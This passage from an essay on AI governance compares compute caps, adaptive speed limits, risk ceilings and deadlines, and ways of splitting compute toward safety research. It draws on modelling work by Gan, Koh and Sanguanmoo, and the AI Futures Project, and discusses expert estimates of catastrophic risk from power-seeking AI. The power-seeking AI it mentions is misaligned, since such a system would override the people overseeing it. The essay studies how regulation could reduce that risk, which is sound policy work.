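Under the simple formula, the government could get the better result in all three cases by always enforcing whichever cap is lower. The limit would stay at 10^24 FLOP for 6.6 years and then halve every year. Danger would arrive after 11.4, 5.1 or 3.3 years, and the average risk would be 23.4 percent. But companies would lose the large early allowance that makes the high falling cap attractive to them.

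An adaptive schedule could restore some of that allowance. If three years of evidence showed that progress was only 3x a year, the government could switch to the high falling cap, which by then would allow 12.5 times as much compute as the low one. Danger would still arrive after 11.4 years. The opposite mistake is harder to correct, because a government that starts with the high cap and then discovers that progress is 16x a year can't undo the training companies have already done.

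Fixed and adaptive rules also leave different things uncertain. In Gan's model, compute floors lengthen the takeoff by 12 months regardless of how productive safety research is, and only the risk varies. A ceiling limits the monthly hazard but lets the delay vary, from 12 months at the productivity Gan fitted to 52 months at a quarter of that productivity. Gan compares this to the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 analysis of prices and quantities. A pollution tax fixes what a firm pays per tonne and leaves the tonnage uncertain, while a quota does the reverse. A government has reason to fix the dates if it mainly fears that a rival will overtake it, or the hazard if it mainly fears a dangerous month.

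*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a theoretical case for limits that adapt. In its model, a regulator and a company are learning about a technology that is either good or bad for society. They learn by scaling it up, which is irreversible, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company is keener on the technology than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't.

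At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. The cap moves as the regulator learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule offers a better worst-case guarantee. If the company has no private information, the regulator can't do better than the path it would choose itself, so that path sets an upper limit on any guarantee. If the company knows more and chooses to go slower than the cap, society benefits too, because anything that holds back a company so keen to scale would also worry society.

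When the technology has a finite number of levels, this cap is also the only one, among rules with that guarantee, that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change may alter its behaviour to influence the new ones. Both results still hold if a bad technology becomes safer over time, for example through safety research.

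In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo found that a fixed tax up to a hard quota protects a regulator who doesn't know how the company learns. They also found that an adaptive quota gives the best guarantee when the regulator learns too. Calero similarly proposes a tax below a cap, but his tax gets steeper with use.

The worst case in these theorems covers what the company might know or want, but the regulator still needs its own probabilities for how dangerous the technology is. The model also includes no rival company or country. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

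An adaptive cap also depends on the measurement used to adjust it. Threefold and sixfold progress per year differ in the compute needed for a given capability by only a factor of two after one year and a factor of eight after three. Both differences are smaller than the 41-fold gap Mertens and colleagues found between efficient and inefficient models inside a single company. A regulator could average over many models to reduce this noise, but a strict cap leaves fewer new ones to test.

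The AI Futures Project would include private tests in its capability index so that companies can't prepare for them. For a ceiling on risk, it would average the forecasts of several outside assessors, giving each assessor's forecast the same weight for every company. Averaging reduces the effect of one assessor's mistake but not of a mistake they all make. The group worries that a ceiling would reward companies for lowering near-term risk without giving them enough reason to do alignment research whose benefits come much later.

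### Promising a ceiling and a deadline together

Governments may want to promise both that AI will never be too dangerous in any month and that a rival won't have time to overtake. Gan tests whether they can. His ceiling allows a hazard of 0.0492 a month across three companies, and his deadline says that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. He keeps the danger of AI fixed and asks how productive safety research has to be, as a fraction of his fitted value:

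1. With no safety knowledge, having the final AI in use would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge, S, therefore has to reach at least ln(2.82/0.0492), or 4.05.
2. At the fitted productivity, a company that put all its compute into safety research would add 0.236 to S each month, so it would need 17.2 months.
3. The takeoff can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. The company can therefore succeed only if research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as in the fit.

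Below 0.57, no rule can meet both promises. At 0.57 or above, meeting both may still be impossible, because the calculation allocates all the compute to safety and none to building the AI.

To find a plan that works, Gan has the company spend the first 12 months on safety research alone, then follow its full-speed path a year late and put all its spare compute into safety. The hazard at the end is twice as high as in the first calculation because moving to a stronger AI is dangerous too, so S has to reach 4.74. At the fitted productivity, the plan brings S to 6.85, so it works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value (4.74/6.85). Between 0.57 and 0.69, we can't tell from Gan's results whether any plan can keep both promises.

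Under this plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the government knew that research productivity was at least as high as in the fit, it could choose a plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research and reduces the loss to 4.1 percent. After those months, 21 percent of compute would go to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers, who would still lose about half the value of the first two years. Customers lose the additional 8.9 percentage points because the government has to prepare for the possibility that research is less productive than in the fit.

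Keeping the hazard within the ceiling doesn't guarantee a low total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Under Gan's first plan the chance is only 8 percent, even if research is 0.69 times as productive as in the fit, because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the takeoff. The plan also relies on early knowledge continuing to work. If half of it stops working by the end, the plan needs research to be more productive than in the fit.

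### Who gives up the compute

A government that wants more safety research can take compute from customers, from capability research or from both. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan limits how much service customers may lose and looks for the division of compute with the lowest risk. His main limit is 11.5 percent of the services that customers would receive during a full-speed takeoff, or about two months' worth. The table shows the lowest risks he found when the division could change up to eleven times during the takeoff.

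| Limit on lost services | Customers supply all the extra safety compute | Research can be cut; freed chips can serve customers after the takeoff | Research can be cut; freed chips can't serve customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 percent | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5 percent | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1 percent | 30% | 21% | 14.5% |

With the smallest limit, timing matters far more than who gives up the compute. Devoting a constant 14.8 percent of compute to safety research leaves a 58 percent risk. Starting with more than a third and lowering the share over time leaves a 51 percent risk, with the same loss to customers. Early on, a company has less compute and weaker models, so customers lose less when it moves a given share to safety research. What it learns then also protects against nearly all of the danger still to come.

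As customers lose more compute, they value the rest more, so under tighter limits it becomes better to cut capability research as well. Most of the cut should come at the start of the takeoff. Gan finds that even under the loosest limit, research should be cut if it uses more than 64 percent of total compute. According to accounts he cites, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share may have been below 64 percent.

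These results compare ways of dividing compute, but they don't rank floors against pauses or ceilings, because the paper includes no ceiling on risk and minimises total hazard directly.

### Where the probabilities come from

Governments have to rely mostly on expert judgment to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree widely. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* collects estimates from AI safety researchers who reviewed Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. The median estimate is about 9 percent. A curve fitted to the estimates puts about one expert in ten above 17 percent and one in twenty above 27 percent. According to the article, two AI experts may answer 15 and 80 percent to the same question, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain.

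Nobody can test an expert's 10 percent estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe the way meteorologists test their forecasts, by making many of them and soon seeing the results. Superforecasters, who have strong records on short-term questions, still disagreed with AI safety experts about the risk after discussing it. The two groups agreed on many predictions about future AI, so better short-term forecasts may not settle the disagreement.

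People who disagree about the full-speed risk can sometimes agree on which cap is safer. If that risk is 10 percent instead of 75 in the running example, the average risk is 2.3 percent under the low fixed cap and 2.9 percent under the high falling one. The low fixed cap is still safer, but its advantage shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.6, so an optimist would give up less to get it.

Choosing a schedule requires forecasts of the risk if the government adopts each one. The AI Futures Project gives illustrative figures of 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent under a well-run ceiling. The group has also estimated the risk under several broader plans, and it cites the difference between its estimates for "Plan C+" and "Plan D" to support its view that the United States could substantially reduce risk by using its lead wisely.

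Such forecasts are even harder to check than ordinary ones because the world follows only one of the schedules, and a single outcome is weak evidence about the risk. If the government imposed the ceiling and no catastrophe followed, that would only weakly favor a true risk of 5 percent over one of 40 percent, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 95 percent in the first case and still 60 percent in the second.

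A conditional forecast can also mislead when the condition is a sign of danger. Governments are more likely to impose a strict cap after a frightening incident. Forecasters might then correctly expect more catastrophes in worlds with strict caps, even if the caps make each of those worlds safer. To avoid this, whoever writes the question could tell forecasters to assume that the government chooses the schedule by lottery.

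Forecasters can at least build a track record on the earlier steps, such as how much compute next year's models will need to match this year's or how quickly a company under a compute cap will improve. These forecasts would help with estimating how long a schedule would delay AI progress, but much less with estimating how much safer the delay makes AI.

### What better information is worth

Information helps a government choose only if it could change the choice. In the running example, a government that knew the rate of algorithmic progress would choose the high falling cap if the rate were 3x and the low fixed cap otherwise. Perfect information about the rate would therefore lower its average risk by two percentage points, from 25.4 to 23.4 percent.

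A realistic study would be worth much less. If a study of whether progress is threefold or faster were right 80 percent of the time in each case, following its result would lower the average risk by 0.4 points. A study that was right 70 percent of the time would be worth nothing for this choice, because even after a finding of threefold progress, the probability that progress was threefold would be only 54 percent, below the 59 percent that would justify switching to the high falling cap.

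Gan's allocation paper shows that which facts are worth learning depends on the options available. He considers 13 versions of how safety research works and assumes the government commits to constant shares of compute before learning which version is true. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't advance capability, the shares that minimise the largest regret are never more than 0.28 points worse than the best shares he tested for each version. Even with low regret, the chosen shares can leave a risk of 99 percent if AI stays dangerous after the takeoff.

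In the other three versions, safety research also speeds up capability research. Under the smallest limit on lost services, the largest regret is then 5.9 points if freed chips can serve customers after the takeoff. Finding out whether this spillover exists would eliminate that regret, but learning whether safety research is weak would not change it. The spillover brings better services sooner, so a government that knew about it could do more safety research within the same limit.

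Measuring how productive safety research is becomes much more valuable when the choice is between compute floors and a ceiling, because a ceiling can be harmful if that research is weak. The measurement could also let a government that has promised both a ceiling and a deadline choose the cheaper plan.

### What people lose by waiting

Restrictions also delay AI's benefits, and some people may die waiting for treatments that AI could have helped to find. With threefold progress, the low fixed cap takes 4.2 years to allow new models as capable as those the high falling cap allows on its first day. A government that chooses the low cap accepts that loss to lower the average risk by 4 points.

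Gan reports lost services and risk separately. A rough way to combine them is to assume that a catastrophe ends all services. About 97 percent of the five-year value in his scenario comes after the takeoff, which carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed. Customers would therefore receive, on average, little more than a quarter of the total. On this assumption, giving up 13 percent of the total to make the takeoff much safer is clearly worthwhile.

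But if the full-speed risk is 5 percent, full speed delivers about 95 percent of the five-year value on average. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's fit, the expensive plan delivers 87 percent and the cheaper one 96 percent. On this measure, someone who thinks the risk is that low is right to reject the expensive plan and has only a slight reason to prefer the cheaper one to full speed.

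Five years is a short period for this comparison, though. A year's delay does limited harm, while a catastrophe also destroys everything that would have come later. Counting more of the future therefore favours restrictions, but giving special weight to people alive now, as Bostrom does, favours shorter restrictions.

Waiting can also mean learning less. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause training looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models haven't caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, and by August the AI Futures Project was citing a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as the kind of safety incident that companies should report in detail. Even so, much of the evidence on algorithmic progress comes from models trained after 2023, so a long pause then would have left regulators with less of it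 now.
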